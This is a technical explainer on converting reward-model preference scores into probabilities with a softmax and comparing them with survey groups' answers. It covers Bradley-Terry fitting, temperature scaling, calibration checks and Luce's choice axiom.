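# Turning preference scores into a probability distribution with a softmax, and comparing it with what groups prefer

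## Preference scores and what a softmax does to them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a query and a candidate response and returns one number, the preference score. Developers train the network on human choices, and a higher score means that people should like the response more. Developers usually use it in place of human judges during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well.

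Researchers can also use the same scores to compare a reward model with groups of people. They give the model a survey question as the query and its permitted answers as the response options, and the model scores every option on the menu (the full set offered together). The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, which researchers can compare with real poll results to see which groups they resemble. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) did this with seven openly available reward models. The value of such a comparison depends on where the scores came from and what the probabilities represent.

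### How choices become scores

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people found it hard to make consistent fine-grained distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful in trials on synthetic tasks. So annotators, the people whose judgments a developer collects, normally see one query with two responses and pick the better one. Preference scores are then inferred from these picks.

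The inference runs through the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a score and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

When a softmax is applied to two options with equal scores, each gets a probability of one half. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option gets 0.73. If they differ by 3, it gets 0.95. No finite gap raises its probability to 1.

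Fitting means adjusting the scores until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the loss for one recorded choice, the quantity that training drives down, as

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

Suppose the current scores put the chosen response 1 ahead. The loss is then −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other response, the loss would be −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training would push the two scores closer together. If annotators kept making that choice, training would reverse the order of the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The logarithm is necessary because, as Lambert points out, maximising the average probability is a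 different objective from maximising the average log-probability. Elle's paper omits the logarithm from its printed loss, but this doesn't affect the results because the audit used reward models that other people had already trained.

The Bradley-Terry model is a strong simplification. Four responses make six pairs, which could in principle have six unrelated probabilities, but the model determines all six from three score gaps. Bradley (1982), one of the two statisticians the model is named after, reported in the review *Paired Comparisons* that it usually fitted well in food and consumer testing. Where it failed, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

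Bradley's method estimates a separate number for each item from the comparisons that include it. Reward modelling has too few comparisons for this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts it with a public arena that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, N responses often come with only N/2 comparisons, so each response is compared with one other, once. The reward model must also score responses that no annotator has seen. Sports analysts have the same problem with a new team, and they predict its strength from features such as its composition or funding. A reward model similarly predicts a response's score from its text. Developers build one by taking a language model, which already turns a passage into a long list of numbers, and adding a small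 final layer that reduces the list to one number.

The network takes one response at a time and outputs a single number as its score. It scores survey answers the same way, even if no annotator ever compared two of them.

Only the differences between scores for the same query are meaningful. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a query leaves all the pair probabilities unchanged, so the training data don't determine the zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* states the general result that the shift can be different for every query. A score of 2.0 on one question and 1.0 on another is therefore not evidence that people like the first answer better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single score is not the probability that a response is correct, and that anyone who needs that probability has to add a separate calibration step. Lambert writes at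 one point that reward models output the probability of a text being "of high quality", but under his formulas this can only be shorthand for the probability of winning a comparison.

### From scores to a distribution

The softmax extends the two-response formula to a menu of any size. Each option gets the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials over the menu:

p(option) = exp(score of that option) / (sum of exp(score) over all options on the menu)

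A survey question might ask how worried people are about some problem and offer four ordered answers, to which a reward model gives the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0.

| Response option | Preference score | Exponential of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.61 |
| Somewhat worried | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.22 |
| Not very worried | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.14 |
| Not at all worried | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.03 |
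| Sum | | 12.124 | 1.00 |

The exponential makes every entry positive, including the one that began at −1.0, and turns gaps between scores into ratios between probabilities. "Very worried" scores 1.0 higher than "somewhat worried", so it is 2.72 times as probable. "Not very worried" scores 1.5 higher than "not at all worried", so it is 4.48 times as probable. If only "very worried" and "somewhat worried" are kept, the probability of "very worried" is 0.61 divided by the sum of 0.61 and 0.22, or 0.73, which is the Bradley-Terry value for a gap of 1. Adding a constant to all four scores does not change the probabilities, as before. Multiplying the scores by a constant does, so analysts may first divide them by a number called the temperature, which is 1 here.

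The softmax formula returns a probability distribution for any four numbers, even ones unrelated to preferences. An output that sums to one is therefore no evidence that it describes anybody's preferences. For it to do so, the scores must already meet some condition before the formula is applied.

According to *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), a softmax recovers the annotators' implicit distribution if they choose by Luce's rule, picking each option with a probability proportional to some fixed weight. The best-fitting score for an option is then the logarithm of its probability in that distribution, plus a constant. The softmax undoes the logarithm, and the constant cancels. In the example, the constant is 2.495, the logarithm of 12.124. Subtracting it from 2.0 gives −0.495, the logarithm of 0.61. The paper calls Luce's rule a reasonable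 hypothesis and leaves its truth as an empirical question.

### Where the formula came from

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and Bradley's interest in it came from taste testing. Flavour has no natural measuring scale and tasters tire, so it is easier to judge a few samples at a time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula further back, to Ernst Zermelo, who worked it out for chess players in the late 1920s. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the rule for any number of options from an axiom about how choice probabilities behave when options are removed. With two options, his rule is the Bradley-Terry model.

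Economists know the softmax as the multinomial logit. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, made it a tool for studying choices between separate alternatives, such as commuting by car, bus or train. The probability in the model can represent everything about the commuter that the researcher did not observe, so it need not mean that the commuter is undecided. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, also remarked that empirical researchers could use or misuse the model without reference to any theory of choice. Someone who applies a softmax to reward scores because the software has a function for it is using the model in this way.

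*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the Bradley-Terry formula to reward models. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the clip they preferred, and a network used the formula to learn a reward from their picks. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models. Labellers picked the best of four texts, so that they compared more texts for each prompt they read, and the team fitted the scores with a softmax over all four.

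Later practice went back to pairwise comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes pairwise labels as the typical data and notes that developers often break longer rankings into pairs. If a reward model is trained on pairs, its distribution over four options is therefore an extrapolation from choices between two.

### One calculation, three readings

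The 0.61 in the example could mean three things. It may describe one person, who would answer "very worried" 61 times out of 100 if asked under similar conditions. It may describe a population in which 61 percent of people give that answer, perhaps each with complete conviction. Or it may be a rule that a chatbot should answer "very worried" in 61 percent of the conversations in which it gets the question. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but different evidence would support each reading.

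With the probabilities above, two people drawn at random give the same answer 44 percent of the time (the sum of the four squared probabilities), whether everyone wavers in the same way or everyone has a fixed opinion and the opinions differ. If one person is asked twice, the two answers match 44 percent of the time when the person wavers and always match when the person's opinion is fixed. Only repeated questions to the same people can tell the cases apart, and preference datasets rarely contain them. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, reported that members of their team agreed with one another on about 60 percent of four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25 percent. That figure measures disagreement between people but doesn't show how often each person would have given a different answer when asked again.

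Christiano and colleagues modeled the probability that an individual prefers one option to another, and they considered the softmax alone inadequate for this. They assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better option is obvious. For "very worried" against "not at all worried", that assumption lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.91. If everyone answers a survey only once, we cannot distinguish such mistakes from a real minority of unworried people.

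A comparison with survey groups requires the population share. Halpern and colleagues define the pair probability this way, as the chance that an annotator drawn at random from the population prefers one response to the other. For the Bradley-Terry formula to give that chance, Sun and colleagues require that each annotator's choice is fixed, that the only randomness is in which annotator is drawn, and that annotators' leanings towards one response over the other follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution. Checking the result requires answers from a sample of the population, weighted to correct for who got into the sample. Elle compares the softmax with proportions of this kind. But the scores reflect the choices of whoever labelled the training data, and those people may not resemble the survey's respondents.

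A small taste test from the 1952 paper, reprinted in Bradley's review, shows that a pooled fit can misdescribe every person in the pool. Two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The fitted probabilities were 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47 for the first judge, and 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17 for the second. Pooling their choices gave 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, which differs from the average of the two judges' distributions (0.29, 0.39 and 0.32). The judges had opposing preferences, but a test on the pooled data found no clear difference between the diets. All these numbers are rough because each judge made only fifteen comparisons, though the judges differed enough for Bradley to attribute the effect of diet to their disagreement.

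*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes each annotator's choice probability from the pooled probability, which is the mean over annotators. The reward model is fitted only to the pooled probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that when labellers differ, the logit is both a description of how a person chooses and an assumption about how to combine the labellers' preferences.

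No poll can establish how often a system should produce each answer. A poll may show that 3 percent of people are not worried at all. A chatbot could express that view in 3 percent of conversations, never, or always alongside the other views, and choosing among these is a decision about what the chatbot is for. Counting its outputs can only show whether the developers got the frequencies they wanted.

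RLHF does contain a formula of this kind. The standard version rewards high scores and penalises drift from the original language model. According to Halpern and colleagues, training would ideally make each response's frequency proportional to its original frequency times the exponential of its score, with the score first multiplied by a constant that sets the strength of the training. The plain softmax is the special case in which that constant is 1 and the original model produced all the options equally often. If the original model instead gave the four answers in the example with frequencies of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the same scores would lead to frequencies of about 0.29, 0.43, 0.26 and 0.015, and "somewhat worried" would be the most common answer.

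## Obtaining the scores and setting their scale

The worry example used four invented scores. To get scores from a real reward model, an analyst enters the survey question as the query and one response option as the reply, runs the model, and records the score. After repeating this for every other option, the analyst puts the scores through the softmax. A survey of 500 questions with four options each takes 2,000 runs. Much of the method's appeal is that the model never writes any text. Elle turned to reward models partly because chatbots often refuse survey questions or give invalid answers.

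### Writing the query

The biggest choice is whether the prompt lists all the answer options. If it doesn't, the model receives only the question and one answer, much like its training data, which pair queries with replies. The score then doesn't depend on the other options. But many survey answers make sense only alongside the other options. "Somewhat worried" is a moderate answer if "very worried" is also offered, but it is the strongest answer if the other options are "a little worried" and "not worried". The survey's respondents saw all the options, so scoring an answer without them is a slightly different task.

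Listing the menu fixes this, but each score can then depend on the other options. The analyst still runs the model separately for each option, but every prompt contains the whole menu. Suppose the analyst drops "not very worried" from the menu. The remaining prompts change, and the scores for "very worried" and "somewhat worried" might go from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.6 and 1.1. The odds between them would then fall from 2.72 to 1.65. With a hidden menu, the two scores would stay the same, and so would the odds, because the softmax computes them from those two scores alone. An analyst who lists the menu therefore can't reuse old scores when the menu changes.

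A listed menu also needs an order, and perhaps numbers or letters. The reply can be the option's full text or only its label. Labels make all replies equally short, but the full text is safer because the model doesn't have to match "B" to an option on the menu, and its training data probably contain few one-letter replies. Order is harder to choose because a model may favour the first or last option. Answers on a scale have only two natural orders, forwards and backwards, and scoring both shows how much the order affects the scores.

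Wording also affects the answers, at least for language models. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) built a benchmark that compares language models with the World Values Survey, an international poll. Google's 2022 model LaMDA gave different answers to nearly equivalent questions about family, depending on whether they used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Results from single prompts were unstable, so the benchmark averages over a set of paraphrases.

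Reward models also react to surface changes. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 60 small reward models on about 100,000 pairs, then measured how much editing the responses changed the scores. In one group of models, adding a heading, quotation mark-up or a label in front of the response moved the score by about 0.17 on average, without changing the content. Edits to length, tone or stance moved it by about 0.48. The typical gap between two competing responses was about 1.1, so the formatting edits moved the score by about 15 percent of that gap.

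Elle tested prompt formats on one survey question, which asked whether robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. The formats differed in whether the prompt listed the menu, whether the list was plain, numbered or lettered, how the options were ordered (up to five random orders), and whether words such as "Question:" introduced each part. Across 265 combinations of model, format and added context, a statistical test found no significant difference in how the options ranked. Elle considered the rankings robust and used one format, with a numbered menu, for the whole audit.

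This is weak support for a softmax. A non-significant result on one question doesn't establish that rankings hold on the others, and Elle acknowledges that the reward values vary with the format. A softmax depends on those values, not just their order. For example, scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for the four worry answers give probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, while scores of 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 keep the same order but give 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21.

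It is therefore worth scoring each question in several formats and averaging each option's scores. Every option needs a score in each format, because changing the format changes the prompt, and only scores for the same prompt are comparable.

Averaging the scores and averaging the probabilities give different results. Suppose one option leads another by 3 in the first order and trails by 1 in the second. The average gap is 1, which gives the option a probability of 0.73. The separate probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, which average 0.61. Averaging the scores makes sense if format effects are noise around one underlying gap. If different respondents saw different orders, averaging the probabilities is closer to how the survey was run.

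Options on the same menu often differ in length. If a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the longer options get a bonus that doesn't cancel in the softmax. A bonus of 0.5 on one option raises its odds against each of the others by 65 percent. An analyst can rewrite every option as a full sentence of similar length, but this may change what the options mean. Johnson's benchmark instead applies a statistical correction for a model's bias towards particular answer phrases.

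### What kind of model gives the score

The meaning of a score gap of 1 depends on the kind of scorer. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, it means odds of about 2.72 to 1 that the higher-scoring option is preferred. Applying the softmax to these scores unscaled (T = 1) converts gaps to odds the same way training did, so it is a sensible starting point.

Some models learn from ratings instead, such as marks from 1 to 5, and the unit of their scores is a convention of the rating form. Two options with marks of 4 and 3 differ by 1, so a plain softmax gives the better one a probability of 0.73. If the same scale were stretched to run from 0 to 100, the marks would be 75 and 50, and the better option would get practically all the probability. Such scores need a temperature to be turned into meaningful probabilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scorer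 that gives a probability to each rating level. That distribution is over the possible ratings of one response, whereas a survey comparison needs a distribution over the options on the menu.

Other models take two responses together and return only the probability that one beats the other. Elle's seven include one from LLM-Blender, a system built on pairwise ranking. Four options make six pairs, or twelve runs if the analyst tries both orders of each pair, and the analyst still has to convert the results into four scores. Analysts usually do this by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the six probabilities as though they were data. The fit may be poor. For example, a pairwise model can rate A above B, B above C and C above A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. The misfit is still useful information, and a model that scores one response at a time can't provide it.

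An ordinary language model can also score the options. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the option's text, given the question. At T = 1, the softmax undoes the logarithm and rescales the options' probabilities to sum to one. These probabilities describe how likely a piece of text is, which depends on its length and on how common the phrase is. If every token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability of 0.5, a two-token answer gets 0.25 and a six-token answer gets 0.016. Dividing the logarithm by the number of tokens removes most of the penalty on longer answers, but it divides scores by different numbers when the options differ in length, and the result no longer has a clear unit.

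A related score avoids part of the problem. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model is, gives the reward that such a model implies:

score = λ × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model) + a constant for the query

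The ratio compares each text's probability after preference training with its probability before, so a phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common. The factor λ is a training setting. If λ was 0.1 and an analyst computes the log-ratio without it, the scores are ten times too large for the formula used in training, and T has to be 10 to compensate. Leaving out the constant doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

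### Why a constant cancels and a multiplier does not

Let the scores on a menu be s₁ to sₙ, and add the same number c to each of them. The probability of option i becomes

exp(sᵢ + c) / Σ exp(sⱼ + c) = exp(c) exp(sᵢ) / (exp(c) Σ exp(sⱼ)) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where Σ is the sum over the menu. The factor exp(c) is common to every term, so it cancels. Software makes use of this by subtracting the highest score from all of them before it takes exponentials. The largest exponential is then 1, and a score of 800 no longer produces a number too big for the computer to store.

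The constant can still mislead anyone who looks at the raw scores. One method in *RewardUQ* trains several scoring layers on the same data and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. If one layer gives two responses 2.0 and 1.0, and another gives them 7.0 and 6.0, the layers seem to disagree by 5 but imply identical probabilities. To prevent this, the developers add a training penalty equal to the square of the sum of the two scores in a pair. The penalty pulls the pair's average toward zero without restricting the gap between the scores.

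Multiplication works differently. With a temperature T, the ratio of two options' probabilities is

p(i) / p(j) = exp((sᵢ − sⱼ) / T)

so dividing the scores by T raises every ratio to the power 1/T. Halving the temperature squares the ratios, and doubling it takes their square roots. The ratio of 2.72 between "very worried" and "somewhat worried" becomes 7.39 at T = 0.5 and 1.65 at T = 2.

| Response option | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
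|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Somewhat worried | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Not very worried | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Not at all worried | −1.0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Changing T never changes the order of the options. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring option approaches 1, and as T grows, all four probabilities approach 0.25. The same scores can therefore give "very worried" any probability between 0.25 and 1. Elle applied the formula to the unscaled scores of seven models from different developers, which amounts to setting T = 1 for all of them, so any difference in their scales affected the probabilities.

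### Why training leaves the scale open

Bradley-Terry training sets the scale when the data contain repeated, conflicting choices, because the loss depends on the size of each score gap. If ten people judge the same pair and seven pick A, the loss is lowest when A's probability is 0.7, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85. A larger gap would raise the loss on the three choices of B by more than it lowered the loss on the seven choices of A.

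Most preference data have one label per pair, so no pair has conflicting labels. If the network can score every chosen response above the rejected one (statisticians call such data separable), multiplying all the scores by a number greater than 1 always lowers the loss, so no finite scale is best. Doubling a gap of 1 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13, and doubling it again lowers it to 0.02. Lin and colleagues give the best gap for a pair considered on its own as log((1 − m)/m), where m is the probability that the label assigns to the rejected response. For m = 0.3, this is 0.85. For an ordinary label, m is zero and the formula has no finite value.

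In practice, a network uses the same parameters for all pairs, and similar pairs with opposite labels limit the gaps. The size of the gaps then depends on decisions unrelated to how strongly people feel. Developers usually stop training early. Lin and colleagues made one pass through their data. Three runs of the standard method that differed only in their random starting point ended with average gaps of 1.45, 1.57 and 1.46. Developers also often penalise large parameters (regularisation). If the score is the output of a final linear layer, halving that layer's parameters halves every score, so a stronger penalty produces a flatter distribution.

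Soft labels give the scale a firmer basis. A soft label gives the share of raters who preferred A, such as 70 percent, while an ordinary label gives only the winner. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares the two in DPO. Training with ordinary labels keeps pushing the predicted preference towards 1, but with soft labels in the standard loss it stops when the prediction matches the label. The paper's experiments used a language model's judgments in place of raters, and such labels would fix the scale to the judging model's confidence.

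Accuracy on pairs, the usual measure of a reward model, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It counts how often the chosen response has the higher score, and multiplying all scores by a positive number doesn't change which is higher. In Lin and colleagues' models, three ways of softening the labels under the standard method reduced the average gap by 10 to 18 percent but changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. If all the gaps in the worry example shrank by 18 percent, "very worried" would drop from 0.61 to 0.55.

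### Fitting the temperature

To fit T, an analyst needs human choices that played no part in training the reward model. For each held-out pair, let d be the score of the response that the person chose minus the score of the other one. The fitted T is the value that minimises

average of log(1 + exp(−d / T))

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with the scores held fixed, so minimizing it over T gives the value that makes the observed choices most likely.

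Suppose that in each of ten held-out pairs the model scores one response 2 points higher than the other, and people prefer that response in seven of them. At T = 1 the higher-scoring response gets a probability of 0.88, and the average loss is 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 from assigning 0.5 to every response. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 when the probability is 0.7. This requires 2/T = 0.85, or T = 2.36. At this temperature "very worried" gets a probability of 0.41.

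Lin and colleagues fitted a separate T for each of their reward models on 11,026 pairs and tested the results on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. For the model trained with the standard method and ordinary labels, the favoured response matched the recorded choice 73.6 percent of the time, and the test loss was 0.514. Giving the favoured response a probability of 0.736 every time would have produced a loss of 0.577, so the size of the score gap carried information about how likely people were to agree. Fitting T removed most of the difference in scale between the models. Those with softened labels and smaller gaps had almost the same loss after fitting, between 0.513 and 0.515.

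The fitted T also reflects the reward model's errors. If the scores were unrelated to people's choices, the best T would be infinite and the softmax would give every option on a menu the same probability, even if people were unanimous. A flat distribution can therefore mean that people are divided or that the reward model is poor, and the likelihood doesn't distinguish between the two.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, instead set T to match human variability. They studied models of vision on a task in which participants pick the odd one out of three images, with a softmax over the three. In an earlier experiment, 30 people had judged the same 1,000 triplets, and a person's answer matched the majority of the others 67.8 percent of the time. They tuned T for each model until answers sampled from that model were as predictable as a person's.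 They point out that fitting T by likelihood makes less accurate models more random, whereas their method gives every model the human level of variability regardless of its accuracy.

In a comparison with a survey, matching variability would keep a poor reward model's output from being mistaken for the views of a divided public. However, the model may then assign high probability to the wrong answer. The method also needs several people's answers to the same items, which surveys supply but most preference datasets don't.

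The choice of people and texts also matters. Pairs of chatbot replies are easy to obtain, but a score gap of 1 between two essays may not mean the same as a gap of 1 between "very worried" and "somewhat worried". *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) calibrates language models acting as judges and includes a check with a separate temperature for each collection of texts. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) proposes learning a temperature for each group of annotators who share a set of values, and averaging the temperatures when an annotation belongs to several groups. A group whose choices follow the scores only loosely would get a high T. If groups differ in this way, a single T makes the distribution too sharp for some and too flat for others.

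### Checking the probabilities

Fitting T finds the best single multiplier for the scores, but even that multiplier may fit the data poorly. The scores are calibrated if the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all pairs where one response gets a probability of 0.7, people should choose that response 70 percent of the time.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the predictions into bins, takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose one bin holds 100 pairs with an average prediction of 0.90, and people agree with the prediction in 80 percent of them. A second bin holds 300 pairs with an average prediction of 0.60, and people agree in 63 percent. The ECE is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.03, or about 0.05.

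Preference files often list the chosen response in a fixed position, which can distort this calculation. If the chosen response always comes first, the first response is chosen 100 percent of the time in every bin. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of simulated control tasks, always puts the preferred item second, so its calibration plots cover only half the range of probabilities. *RewardUQ* enters every pair twice, once in each order, with the label reversed to match. An analyst can also measure how often people choose the response the model favours.

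It is best to report the loss on held-out choices along with the ECE, because a useless model can have a low ECE. When each pair appears in both orders, a model that always predicts 0.5 has an ECE of exactly zero, but its loss on held-out choices shows that it is useless.

Recent results for pairs are fairly good. *RewardUQ* trained reward models based on Qwen 3 language models on about 62,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. All the methods it compared had an ECE below 0.1 at the two model sizes examined in detail. The selection procedure had required an ECE of at most 0.05 on data like the training data, so the RewardBench result also tests how well calibration carries over to different data. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 0.5, and those further from 0.5 were slightly overconfident.

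*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* fitted a temperature to the differences between judge models' scores for two answers. For seven of eight judges, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.027 and 0.058, and predictions closely matched human agreement from 0.5 to 0.95. The fit left out comparisons that people had called a tie, so it missed some of the hardest pairs, and we can learn little from it about how to treat people who are indifferent.

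*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an ECE of 26.7 percent on RewardBench for a 32-billion-parameter baseline model. The paper's own two models of that size had ECEs of 10.6 and 5.2 percent and were also more accurate, at 81 and 91 percent compared with the baseline's 70. The test grouped ratings into bad, normal and good and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and human checkers had verified. It measured whether a model's confidence matched its chance of being correct, on items that were supposed to have a correct answer.

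A survey question about worry has no correct answer, and good calibration in these tests doesn't guarantee accurate population shares. If a model predicts 0.7 for each of 100 pairs, it is calibrated if people split 70 to 30 on every pair, but also if everyone prefers the option the model favors on 70 pairs and the other option on the remaining 30. Distinguishing these cases requires answers from many people to the same item, because they look identical with only one label per pair. In the second case, the predicted share is wrong for every pair, by 30 or 70 percentage points.

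### From pairs to a longer menu

A temperature fitted to choices between two options may be wrong for a choice among four, even when the scores are right. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random one time in ten. Suppose also that everyone prefers option A and is indifferent between B, C and D. In a choice between A and B, 90 percent pick A deliberately and half of the remaining 10 percent pick it by chance, so A gets 95 percent. A softmax with T fitted to such pairs makes A 19 times as probable as each other option. With all four options available, it gives A a probability of 19/22, or about 86 percent. In fact, 90 percent still pick A deliberately and a quarter of the rest pick it by chance, so its true share is 92.5 percent. To match that share, the softmax would have to make A 37 times as probable as each other option, which requires a temperature about 18 percent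 lower.

The error can go either way, depending on how people's choices depart from the softmax. The remedy is to fit T on full menus. If a group's share for each option is known, the quantity to minimise is

−Σ share(option) × log p(option)

averaged over questions, with p from the softmax at temperature T. When the shares are unweighted, this is the same likelihood as before, with every respondent counted.

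T should be fitted on different questions from those used for the comparison. It affects every alignment score, and choosing it to match a group's answers will make the reward model look closer to that group. An analyst can fit T on half of the questions and compare distributions on the other half. The analyst can also fit T separately for questions with two, three, four and five options. If the values differ widely, no single temperature will suit all the questions, and the softmax itself may be the wrong choice.

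## What must be true of choices for the softmax to hold

The softmax can fit any distribution of choices on a single menu, provided no option has a share of zero. Suppose 40 percent of a group choose option A, 30 percent choose B, 20 percent C and 10 percent D. If an analyst enters the logarithms of these shares (about −0.92, −1.20, −1.61 and −2.30) as scores, the softmax returns exactly 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A perfect fit to one menu is therefore no evidence that people choose in the way the formula describes.

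The assumptions start to matter when the scores come from choices other than the ones being predicted. A reward model learns its scores from pairs, and the analyst then applies them to a menu of four options and compares the result with the choices of different people. Four options can form 11 menus of two or more: six pairs, four sets of three and the full set. The choice probabilities on these menus can include 17 independent numbers, but the softmax computes them all from three score gaps, so most of the 17 are predictions that could be wrong.

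The classic conditions for these predictions to hold assume data on every possible menu, or on every pair of options. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that real datasets typically have neither, and they give conditions that work for any collection of menus.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's axiom is about what happens when someone removes options from a menu. Let T be the full menu and S a smaller menu taken from it. Let p_T(i) be the probability of choosing option i from T, and p_T(S) the probability that a choice from T is one of the options in S. The axiom requires that

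p_S(i) = p_T(i) / p_T(S)

To predict choices from the smaller menu, we drop the removed options and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

To get from here to the softmax, give each option the weight vᵢ = p_T(i). Since p_T(S) is the sum of the weights in S, the axiom becomes

p_S(i) = vᵢ / Σ vⱼ

where the sum runs over S. Now let sᵢ = log vᵢ. Each weight is then exp(sᵢ), and the formula is the softmax. The argument works for every S, so a single set of scores covers every menu that can be made from T. It also runs backwards: choices that follow a softmax with fixed scores satisfy the axiom. Luce proved this in 1959, and Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, builds on it.

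The axiom is a stronger assumption than it appears. In the worry example, the four answers had probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. If the survey drops "very worried", the axiom predicts 0.57 for "somewhat worried", 0.35 for "not very worried" and 0.08 for "not at all worried". If these are population shares, about 8 percent of the people who would have said "very worried" would switch to "not at all worried". One would expect nearly all of them to choose "somewhat worried", the closest remaining answer.

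### The same formula from random terms

A random utility model also leads to the softmax. In this model, each chooser adds a random term to every option's score and picks the option with the highest total. In *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang and Ying (2024) call the score a public utility, which everyone shares, and the random term a private utility. More people prefer whichever of two options has the higher public utility, and the size of that majority depends on how the private utility is distributed.

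The result is a softmax if the random terms are independent of one another and all follow the Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential:

P(X ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x))

The graph of the standard Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right, a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 1.28. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley found the distribution's connection with Luce's axiom in the 1960s. The proof Yellott gives turns the search for the highest total into a race.

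Let Y be a random waiting time with P(Y > y) = exp(−y). Then −log Y has the Gumbel distribution, so we can write each random term as −log Yᵢ. With vᵢ = exp(sᵢ) as before, an option's total is

sᵢ − log Yᵢ = −log(Yᵢ / vᵢ)

The highest total therefore belongs to the option with the smallest Yᵢ / vᵢ. This ratio is also a waiting time, and it exceeds t with probability exp(−vᵢt). We can picture each option as having an alarm clock that rings after this time. Clocks for options with larger weights ring sooner on average, and the chooser takes the option whose clock rings first.

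For option i to win at time t, its clock must ring at that moment, which has probability density vᵢ exp(−vᵢt), and every other clock must still be silent, which has probability exp(−vⱼt) for each. The terms are independent, so we can multiply these and then integrate over all possible times:

p(i) = ∫₀^∞ vᵢ exp(−vᵢt) · Π exp(−vⱼt) dt = vᵢ ∫₀^∞ exp(−Vt) dt = vᵢ / V

The product runs over all the other options, and V is the sum of all the weights, including vᵢ. The last integral equals 1/V, which gives the softmax.

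In this derivation, multiplying every random term by the temperature T has the same effect on choices as dividing every score by T. A high temperature therefore means that the random terms are large compared with the score gaps.

Sun and colleagues treat the logistic leanings mentioned earlier as differences between an annotator's biases towards the two responses. If those biases are independent Gumbel terms with the same scale, every difference is logistic, including the difference between A and C, which is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. The sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic, but these two differences aren't independent because both contain the bias towards B.

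### Could other random terms give the same choices?

Yellott's main result is that a random utility model allows exactly the same choice probabilities as Luce's axiom, on three options and all their pairs, if and only if its random terms are Gumbel. Their mean and scale don't matter. The result requires the terms to be independent and have the same distribution. It also requires the cumulative distribution of the difference between two terms to be continuous and strictly increasing along the whole number line. This excludes terms confined to a finite range and keeps every choice probability strictly between 0 and 1.

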